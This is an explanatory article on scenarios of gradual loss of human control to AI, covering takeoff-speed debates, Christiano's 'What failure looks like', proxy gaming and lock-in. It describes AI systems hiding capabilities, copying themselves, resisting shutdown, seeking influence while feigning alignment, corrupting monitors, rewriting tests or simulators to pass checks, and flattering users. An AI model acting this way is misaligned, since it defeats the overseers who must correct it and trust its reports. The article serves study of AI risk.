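# Stories of gradual loss of control to AI, from "What failure looks like" to gradual disempowerment

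## Sudden takeover, slow takeoff and what each assumes

In scenarios of gradual loss of control to AI, people lose their say over the future across years or decades as AI systems spread through the economy and the state, usually without any single machine suddenly seizing power. In the best-known earlier accounts of AI catastrophe, one system became far more capable than people within days or weeks and took over before anyone could respond. From 2019 on, starting with Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", several researchers described how things could go wrong in a world where AI improves more evenly and people already rely on it for much of their work before any disaster. The older and newer accounts disagree about how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming, and about how many systems and owners share the power when it does.

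### The sudden-takeover scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the sudden takeover scenario its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for a similar picture for years before.

The sudden takeover story begins with rapid self-improvement. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system that is good enough at it can design a better system, which is in turn better at design. Bostrom calls the starting point a seed AI and the runaway process an intelligence explosion. In a written debate with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky sketched how this might happen inside a company. The company uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, then sets the next generation to work on itself. The results excite the staff, who put in ten times the computing power. The resulting system reasons generally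 enough to realize that people are watching and that it should hide what it can do. It builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet, and that version steals processors and runs experiments until it is superintelligent.

The lead gained in this way becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a superiority large enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. The entry adds that this depends on the agent's surroundings, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The advantage therefore depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, and a project that goes from ordinary to superhuman in a week needs only a week's head start over its rivals. Yudkowsky argues that no smaller attempt would come first as a warning, because a small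 gain in ability produces a large change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean still expects its operators to catch it, so it waits until it can hide everything.

These steps imply that people have one chance to get it right. Reason's review of Bostrom's book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, explains his view that developers must work out how to control an AI before they turn it on, because a running system will resist changes to its final goals. It will resist even without malice, because it would achieve less of its current goal if someone gave it a different one. Engineers normally learn by building a thing, watching it fail and repairing it, but in this scenario the first serious failure leaves nobody able to repair anything. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an interview with Bostrom, also reports his view that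 humankind gets only one try at the transition.

Politics and economics hardly matter in the sudden takeover story. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone died within seconds. In this scenario, courts, markets and regulators still work normally on the last day but make no difference to the outcome.

### Slow takeoff

"Takeoff" means the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test for its speed in his February 2018 blog post "Takeoff speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. The test covers only the order of these doublings, not their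 dates.

Even a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, would be fast by today's standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. That is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Christiano's slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent, more than six times today's rate, before output first doubled in a single year, which takes growth of 100 per cent. Bostrom had used the word differently. His slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who compared the definitions for the research group AI Impacts. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow would usually be moderate for Bostrom.

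It could also look abrupt to those living through it. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives a simple model in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let AI output triple every year and hold human output fixed at 1:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
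| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Growth in AI output almost doubles total output between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the small remainder. Total output then doubles again in one year. This meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff, yet the first year would be hard to tell from a normal one. Threefold annual growth in AI output is also about the fastest that meets the condition. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was half of human output. The economy would have grown by only about half in the four years before, and the takeoff would count as fast.

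Some people dislike the term "slow takeoff" because newcomers hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is far off. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* therefore recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but the older name has stuck. Contrary to the newcomers' impression, Christiano claimed that AI has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems already change the world before the strongest ones exist.

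Economic history gives only weak reassurance that the approach will be smooth. Kokotajlo checked estimates of gross world product for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Such abrupt growth is rare by this count, but the prehistoric figures are sparse, and one of the exceptions coincides with the invention of farming, a change that people compare with AI.

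Christiano's main argument, which rests on incentives, is that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is almost as useful, so people will already be using it. The standard objection is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no technology. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly and should see it rise steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a small design change during evolution still produced skill in many fields at once, and AI developers may stumble on such a change too. He also doubats that weaker systems would be widely used in the economy, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the rest of the delay is bureaucratic.

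That last point is a stronger objection to using world output as the measure than to the idea of smooth progress, since AI could improve steadily in the laboratory while regulation kept its effects out of the economic statistics. Neither man had evidence about chimpanzees that would force the other to concede. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

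### Why wide deployment calls for a different story

If Christiano is right that AI will be everywhere before it is dangerous, several assumptions of the sudden-takeover scenario fail. Many companies and governments would run AI systems, and the best system's rivals would not be far behind it. Researchers call such a world multipolar, meaning that several actors hold power and none can overrule all the others. In Alexander's summary, the outcome of a slow takeoff depends less on any one agent and more on ordinary political and economic competition.

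A slow takeoff also gives people practice at correcting AI systems. Systems fail in small ways first, customers complain, engineers fix faults, and legislators have some years to pass laws. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe under these conditions has to explain why all that correction was not enough, which someone predicting a sudden takeover does not. Part of the explanation may be that people become dependent on AI during the same years. A firm that has handed its accounts, purchasing and hiring to AI, and has let go the staff who did that work, cannot easily switch the systems off when it begins to distrust them. Competition pushes firms towards this dependence, since a firm that holds back loses business to one that does not.

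A slow takeoff makes a multipolar world more likely but does not guarantee it. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", that one actor might pull decisively ahead even in a gradual takeoff. A one-year lead matters much more when the economy doubles every year than when it grows by 3 per cent a year.

Wide deployment also shows the limits of intent alignment, a term used throughout the debate. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator in this sense if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants, and who is still aligned despite misunderstandings or mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he gave the stock example of a misaligned system, one that wants to fill the future with paperclips while humanity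 wants to flourish. Intent alignment describes only the relation between one system and one operator. It doesn't cover whether the operator wants anything good for other people, or the combined effect of a million aligned systems working for a million competing operators. These questions can't be postponed in a multipolar world, as they could be if one machine decided everything and its goals were the first problem to solve.

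A "proxy" is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimize in place of what people care about. For example, a school that wants educated pupils may end up working to raise test scores. A proxy is useful as long as it improves along with the real aim, but it becomes a problem when someone optimizes it so hard that it no longer tracks that aim.

### Two precursors

Parts of the newer accounts appeared before Christiano's March 2019 essay. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies replace its original customers. Each replacement makes sense to someone who wants profit,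 but the resulting economy grows quickly without serving anyone.

Alexander raised a serious objection to his own idea. The first companies exist to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so every chain of demand should lead back to a human buyer. He saw two ways this might fail. A closed loop might form by accident, for example if a steel producer accepted mining robots as payment and a robot maker accepted steel. Small distortions might also add up. If each of a hundred layers of companies served the layer below slightly badly, the hundredth could be far from anything a person wants. He did not claim to know whether a whole economy could drift like this. He was more confident that profit is a flawed proxy for what people want. People want companies to make money without doing harm, but money is much easier to measure than harm, so companies look for gaps in the rules, and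 more intelligent companies would find more of them.

Political scientists reached a related idea from the study of war. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) noted that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something unintended, and misuse, where a person does something unethical with it. The paper added structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people compete. Its historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent reading helped cause a war that many of them saw as defensive. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove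 it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe have a stronger example in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

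Neither work describes a full path from ordinary AI to a permanent loss of human control. The machine economy Alexander imagined could lead to that loss, but he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could form. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about crises, markets and accidents on a familiar scale.

### What a failure story can establish

A failure story is a concrete sequence of events that ends badly, told so that readers can test each link. It serves as a counterexample. One believable story with smooth progress and a bad ending is enough to refute the claim that smooth progress guarantees safety, even if that exact sequence is very unlikely. Yudkowsky used his sketch of the self-improving company this way, and he complained that readers tended to treat such a sketch as the foundation of his whole view and to think that any departure from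 it refuted him.

The story doesn't include an estimate of its own probability. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told, because it is one more thing that has to happen. The general kind of failure it illustrates may still be much more probable than any single version. Estimating that probability requires evidence from outside the story about whether the individual links hold in real institutions, and a judgement about how people would respond once they saw the trouble coming.

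## Christiano's first story: society optimizes what it can measure

Part I of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes a society that gets steadily better at reaching its targets while those targets have less and less to do with what people want. The story doesn't require a war or machines that hide their plans, but it does assume that researchers fail to solve intent alignment, so developers can reliably aim AI only at goals they can measure. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper." Part II covers AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

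### How the story runs

The story starts from a limit of trial and error, which works only when results come quickly and are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. But helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice requires understanding the question, because it may take decades to find out whether the vote led to the kind of society he wants. Christiano gives similar examples. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, to raise people's stated satisfaction than to improve their lives, and to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

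Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it works by trial and error on an enormous scale. A system can compare millions of strategies if it has a way to score them, while progress on goals without a score still depends on people thinking. Human deliberation about the future now has a real influence on where society goes, but Christiano expects it to lose influence relative to methods that trial and error keeps improving. AI could also help people reason and resist manipulation, but developers of such tools would face the same difficulty, since it is easier to score whether advice is persuasive than whether it is good.

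Organizations then use these systems to pursue proxies. Companies pursue profit, which at first mostly means selling people things they want. As optimization gets stronger, it comes to mean manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors try to use their gains to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police forces aim for fewer complaints and a stronger feeling of safety, and eventually get both by hiding their failures and intimidating people who might complain. Legislators want laws that seem to solve problems, and the most effective way to get them is to weaken the public's ability to see the problems. All these proxies work well early on, which gives people a good reason to hand more over to the systems.

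For a while people notice the faults and repair them by improving the measures or banning particular tactics. But as the economy becomes more complex, repairs become too hard for people to judge without help. People then use AI to design and judge repairs, and that AI also needs a score to optimize. For example, a regulator might choose the auditing method that is followed by the fewest scandals, and so end up with the one that best hides them. Eventually millions of systems work against any large reform because it would lower their scores.

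In Christiano's story, people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. For some time, they really do get richer. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem, but its campaigns for reform lack a clear target, and a state that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people sincerely disagree about whether things are going badly, because the process looks like corporate lobbying and other familiar failures, and because they can't easily tell whether the AI systems' goals are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the end, human values are one of many influences on the future, and not a strong one.

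The essay has only a few sentences on the shift from faults that people can repair to faults they can't, but most of the later argument about Part I concerns that shift.

### The mathematics of proxy failure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In the simplest mathematical version, an option has a true value V, and the proxy score is V plus an error E. Suppose that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of an option with proxy score s is then

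s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

V and E have equal variances, so on average each makes up half of the score, and an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. About one option in 430 scores 4 or more, so a person who picks the highest-scoring of several hundred options will probably get a true value of about half the score.

This is disappointing but harmless, because a higher score still means a higher expected value, however hard the person searches. Noisier measurement only makes expected value rise more slowly with the score. If the error had nine times the variance of the value, a score of 4 would mean an expected value of 0.4.

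The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, or how often each produces extremes. An extreme score can come from an exceptional value, an exceptional error, or a fairly large amount of both. When both variables are normal, it nearly always comes from a fairly large amount of both, because extremes of either one are very rare. A heavy-tailed error is huge much more often. The table keeps V as before and compares the normal error with one that follows the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, with scale 1.

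| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | about 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an option that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary one with an enormous error. Its expected value falls back towards 0, the expected value of a random choice, so the search gains nothing. Company profits could behave this way if fraud can inflate them almost without limit and good management cannot. The company reporting the highest profits would then probably be committing fraud.

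*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for the training of language models. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence, hoping to stop it from exploiting errors in its reward. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, while their true value stays about the same as the original model's. When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty works and optimization increases true value.

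Heavy tails alone only return people to where they started. Optimization leaves them worse off only if pursuing the proxy reduces something they value that the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise the attributes in its objective only by lowering the others.

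Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, none can fall below 0, and the robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The robot then raises these two to about 7.1 each and drives the others to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

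Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough brings utility below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The theorem assumes that the robot never stops optimizing and the person never changes the objective, and outcomes are much better when either assumption fails.

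Real models lose value in this way too. In 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It compared pairs of answers, and from its choices they trained smaller proxy models to predict which answers it preferred. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and watched the gold score. In one method, the language model wrote n answers and the experimenters kept the one that the proxy rated highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

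R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and falls below its starting point once d exceeds α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more training data led to a better gold score. Gao and colleagues note that independent normal error could not produce this shape, because the gold score would then rise for as long as the proxy score did.

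In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later repeated the experiment to study how far the amount of human feedback limits the gain. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By this rule, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. In both sets of experiments a model stood in for human judgement, so the curves show how a proxy departs from another model's preferences and only suggest how it would depart from people's interests.

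Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the theory further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes and show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or clumsy behaviour is safe, and a suitably limited agent does useful work. They imagine an agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but there are too many others to list in advance. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one group of outcomes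 reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, because people can usually generalize from one bad result to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been benign and that designers could usually fix them.

### Why the drift might become permanent

This mathematics doesn't explain why people would leave a failing proxy in place. Sam Clarke addressed that question in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) and identified five factors that could make the drift Christiano describes irreversible.

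One is competition over short-term goals. A police chief who believes a crime-prediction algorithm is biased still has to meet a budget and a crime target, and without the algorithm the chief may miss the target and lose the job. Clarke used this example because US police departments kept using predictive algorithms that were biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on the post that it was a clear case, because people who could weigh all the long-term effects might still prefer less crime at lower cost with a biased algorithm to more crime at higher cost with biased officers. Clarke accepted the point but added that adopting such an algorithm sets a precedent for later, more powerful ones.

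Regulatory capture makes the problem worse, because people who profit from a proxy will pay to protect it. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted new rules after problems with user data and misinformation in the 2016 election.

People may also be honestly unsure whether anything is wrong. Defenders of the system can point to rising figures, because the AI systems are raising them, while critics have only a feeling that life could be better. Misinformation adds to the confusion even if nobody believes it, because it divides the attention of people who might otherwise have acted together.

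Dependence would make it hard to stop using AI, even if people agreed to. Clarke expects that if researchers showed that electricity would harm humanity in the long run, people would try to modify the grid and attack the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity. A firm that no longer had its old staff would struggle to stop using AI, and so could a whole society, because it would have little reason to keep training doctors, lawyers and managers once machines did their work.

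The remaining factor is opposition from the AI systems themselves. A system that makes everything look fine removes the motive for reform without confronting anyone. Other systems might act to protect their scores, and Clarke thinks much depends on how general they are. A police system that tries to minimize complaints by the end of the day might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not spend years teaching the public that complaining is useless. A more general system might divide its opponents, or cut funding for research into AI that could pursue hard-to-measure goals.

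Clarke looked for the same factors in history. Competition, lobbying and doubt all delayed action on climate change, although the damage is permanent for physical reasons. Early farmers outnumbered and displaced foragers, even though farming arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years. After some generations the farmers could not have returned to foraging, because there were too many of them and they had lost the skills.

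His closest parallel is New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Their tribes later traded land to the British for guns and tools, partly because tribes with guns devastated those without. The trade made them richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

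These cases show that the factors are real and can work together, but Clarke picked them because they ended badly, and he lists looking for cases without lock-in as future work. New Zealand also fits Part I imperfectly. The British had their own aims, gained power through trade and then used it, which is closer to influence-seeking than to bad measurement.

Clarke does not claim to know how bad a locked-in world would be either. The possibilities he describes range from slow extinction, to comfortable but empty lives in addictive virtual worlds, to a world better than today's in which people get only a small part of what the future could have offered.

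### Evidence from single models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage doubtful ideas. The company began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results.

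This is a small example of Christiano's first step. OpenAI could measure approval more easily than helpfulness, and approval took priority even though people inside the company had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI was able to fix the problem quickly because ordinary users could recognize the flattery and the company had an older version to go back to. A model that slowly shifted its users' opinions while they rated it highly would be much harder to catch.

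AI systems also exploit the tests people use to judge their abilities. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that modified the tests of their own code to raise their benchmark scores. METR, a research organization, estimates AI systems' "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure because the model did not do the task as intended, or as a success because it reached the result the test checks for, which makes the model look more capable. People use such estimates to decide how much work to give a system, so an inflated estimate can lead them to trust the system with more than it can do.

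Both cases show that optimizing leading models against a faulty score produces the expected faults, and that developers do not always see them before release. They are weak evidence about whole societies. A single company controlled GPT-4o's training, had a reason to fix it and could do so without anyone's agreement, but nobody has such control over a market or a legal system. Societies also have courts, newspapers and rival firms, which a training run lacks. Better evidence would come from comparing institutions, such as checking whether police forces that let AI choose their tactics report less crime while surveys of victims find no change.

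### The record of ordinary institutions

Critics can reply that people have always lived with bad measures and have usually corrected them. Clarke himself supplies some of the evidence. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, influences officers' pay and promotion, and officers responded by recording less crime than there was. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. But people uncovered the manipulation, and 40 per cent is still a large fall, although other reforms may have caused it. Academics complain about the pressure to publish, but academia still produces much important work. YouTube's recommendation system first maximized clicks, but the company later changed it to take account of viewers' feedback.

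Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this objection some theoretical support. They also analyse a person who regularly revises the robot's objective, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot does not waste resources, every round can leave the person better off, even though each objective is incomplete. This guarantee requires that the robot change the world slowly enough for people to react, and that it never interfere with their ability to revise the objective. Human institutions have mostly met these conditions because the people who gamed the measures worked at the same speed as the people who checked them, but AI systems could violate both conditions.

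To correct a failing measure, people also need a source of information that the measure has not corrupted. In New York, interviews with officers provided one. If the same AI systems recorded the crimes, conducted the interviews and wrote the summaries for the mayor, people might never discover the gap between 80 and 40 per cent.

Commenters on Clarke's post debated how much AI would obscure the way institutions work. Clarke had argued that people can look inside human institutions and catch those who tamper with measurements, while machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a neural network more easily than a brain, so an institution that replaced its staff with AI one by one would remain about as open to inspection as before. Another commenter pointed out that it is easier to learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's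 algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke conceded that Part I sounds more like AI replacing individual people, but thought competition might push firms to reorganize around AI in ways that nobody could follow. Shah agreed that this was possible and said his own argument that institutions would stay open to inspection was not particularly strong.

History is therefore evidence that bad proxies alone are not enough to ruin a society, but it doesn't show what happens when optimization outpaces the people who correct it. It also weakens the claim that the drift would be permanent. Competition, lobbying, doubt and dependence can delay a repair for decades and cause great harm, as they have with climate change, but people who still understand the problem and can still change the machines may eventually repair them. A society that depends on AI does not have to keep a badly designed version of it.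 The loss would last only if people could no longer see what is wrong or no longer had the power to change it, and both could happen if AI systems worked to prevent correction. Shah, too, considered dependence and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in. On this reading, the loss in Part I would be permanent only with some of the influence-seeking that Christiano describes in Part II.

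## Christiano's second story: systems that seek influence

Part II of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that Christiano calls influence-seeking, meaning that their behaviour tends to expand their own power or resources, whatever else they aim at. In Part I, people lose control of society because they give machines poor targets, whereas in Part II some of the machines only act as if they were pursuing those targets, and keep this up for years. Christiano calls the ending "going out with a bang" because it comes suddenly, but by then people have gradually come to rely on AI for most of what they do.

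### How influence-seeking could get through training

Christiano starts with examples from outside AI. Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth all tend to increase their own influence, and things that do so come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back. Nobody has to plan this. An official who uses every promotion to win the next one will probably end up running more of the ministry than a colleague who cares only about the work.

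Training could produce the same pattern because it is a search. It tries huge numbers of policies, meaning ways of turning what a system observes into what it does, and refines those that score well. If progress continues, Christiano expects the search to find policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. Suppose one such policy aims at what its developers want and another aims at influence. Developers deploy systems that perform well and discard the others, so the second policy's best way to gain influence is also to perform well. Both policies do the task well, so developers who look only at the score can't tell them apart.

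Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries because many different goals make influence useful, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. He is partly reassured because training changes policies gradually. A system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too crude to gain anything by pretending, and later training would build on that. But he doubts that this protection lasts. If a system becomes sophisticated enough to pretend while its grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect, a slightly stronger drive for influence would raise its score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it is possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

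One commenter on the essay doubted this, citing an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting bonus items for points and never finishing the race. If influence helps with any goal, the commenter asked, why didn't the system finish the race to win its developers' trust, so that they would leave it running and it could collect bonuses forever? The reply was that the main worry begins with selection inside the training process, which may favour influence-seeking whatever goal the developers wrote down, rather than with a goal for which influence happens to be useful. The system was also unaware that it had developers, so it is weak evidence about systems that are aware of theirs.

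Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove once they existed. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and straightforward, then appearing that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. A careless test could even favor influence-seeking systems, because they would work hard to pass it, while an honest system might fail by accident.

Christiano compares efforts to detect and suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system. These efforts work only while the detectors, human or machine, understand more than the systems they monitor. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the detectors must be AI too, and developers have to train them and select the ones that perform well. That process could also produce influence-seeking detectors, and a compromised detector would help other influence-seekers more than having no detector.

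Christiano thinks none of this depends on the details of neural networks, because engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it performs better are also searching by trial and error. As a partial remedy, he suggests not training a whole system on its final results alone, so that its reasoning stays easier for people to understand. But if influence-seeking systems appeared anyway, a complicated economy would give them many places to expand.

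### Correlated automation failure

At first these systems gain influence by being useful, such as by earning money for their owners, giving sensible policy advice and trying to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People generally understand the danger, but they can't easily tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning before acting. Christiano adds that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized one to learn from.

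Meanwhile society grows more dependent on AI, until it could not recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. To see why the correlation matters, suppose that ten systems run a country's essential services, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. The failures may be independent, or they may all come from one shared cause. In the middle row of the table, the shared cause accounts for half of each system's risk.

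| Source of failures | At least one system fails | Two or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.4% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Half from a shared cause | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| All from a shared cause | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each system is equally reliable in all three rows, and the average number of failures is one every ten years. An engineer who tested the systems one at a time could not tell which row the country was in. Yet the chance of losing everything in a given year rises from practically zero with independent failures to one in a hundred with one shared cause. The shared cause also means that all the systems fail together about once a century, instead of one failing about once a decade, so people get less practice at repairs and have less reason to keep spare capacity.

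In Christiano's story, AI systems fail in a cascade. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack puts a few systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they fail. Their failures disturb the conditions for other systems, which fail in turn, and frightened people make mistakes too. Systems can also fail together without a cascade, because they are copies of one model with the same flaw.

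Influence-seeking is another reason many systems could fail at once. While society could still recover from a breakdown, a system that rebelled would lose the position it had built up. Once society could not recover, the same system might gain more by securing power over whatever came afterwards. This change reaches all such systems at about the same time, so they might turn together without having agreed to. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a crisis, because that is probably when recovery would first become impossible. A later review of the essay described the result as a "treacherous turn" that happens piecemeal across many systems. A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so.

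Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this step in the comments. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He noted that humanity might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and make a binding deal. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many military commanders took power during China's warlord era without close coordination. In his view, leaders of rich democracies don't attempt coups because they would gain little. Ngo replied that arranging a catastrophe would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

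The essay gives little detail about this part of the story. Another commenter, who had returned to it looking for examples, complained that it doesn't explain what the failing systems do, whether they need control of armies or infrastructure, or how well they must cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. The commenter came away thinking the scenario less likely. In the essay, Christiano argues that any precise picture of a catastrophe is bound to be improbable. That is a reasonable defence for leaving out details, but the central claim is about whether people could recover. The calculation above shows that correlation would be dangerous, but not that real systems would be correlated enough to pose that danger.

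People have rebuilt after wars and collapses, but Christiano thinks this disaster would be different because capable influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people could not get rid of them.

### Ignored orders and the question of force

Part II also includes a version without visible destruction. As police forces, ministries and armies automate, a leader's control comes to depend on a chain of machines that nobody fully understands. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government panics, but its response relies on the same kind of machinery and fails in the same way. The leaders keep their titles but no longer control anything. Influence-seeking systems might also reach this outcome legally or by manipulation.

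Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from AI, objected in the comments that Christiano's quiet phrasing in such passages misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies. As evidence he pointed to a Vox article whose author had taken the first story to be about human irrelevance and the second about a breakdown followed by persuasive machines giving bad advice. Shulman expected that any army worth having would by then be robotic, and that the AI systems would end up controlling or creating military force that humanity could not defeat even if it united.

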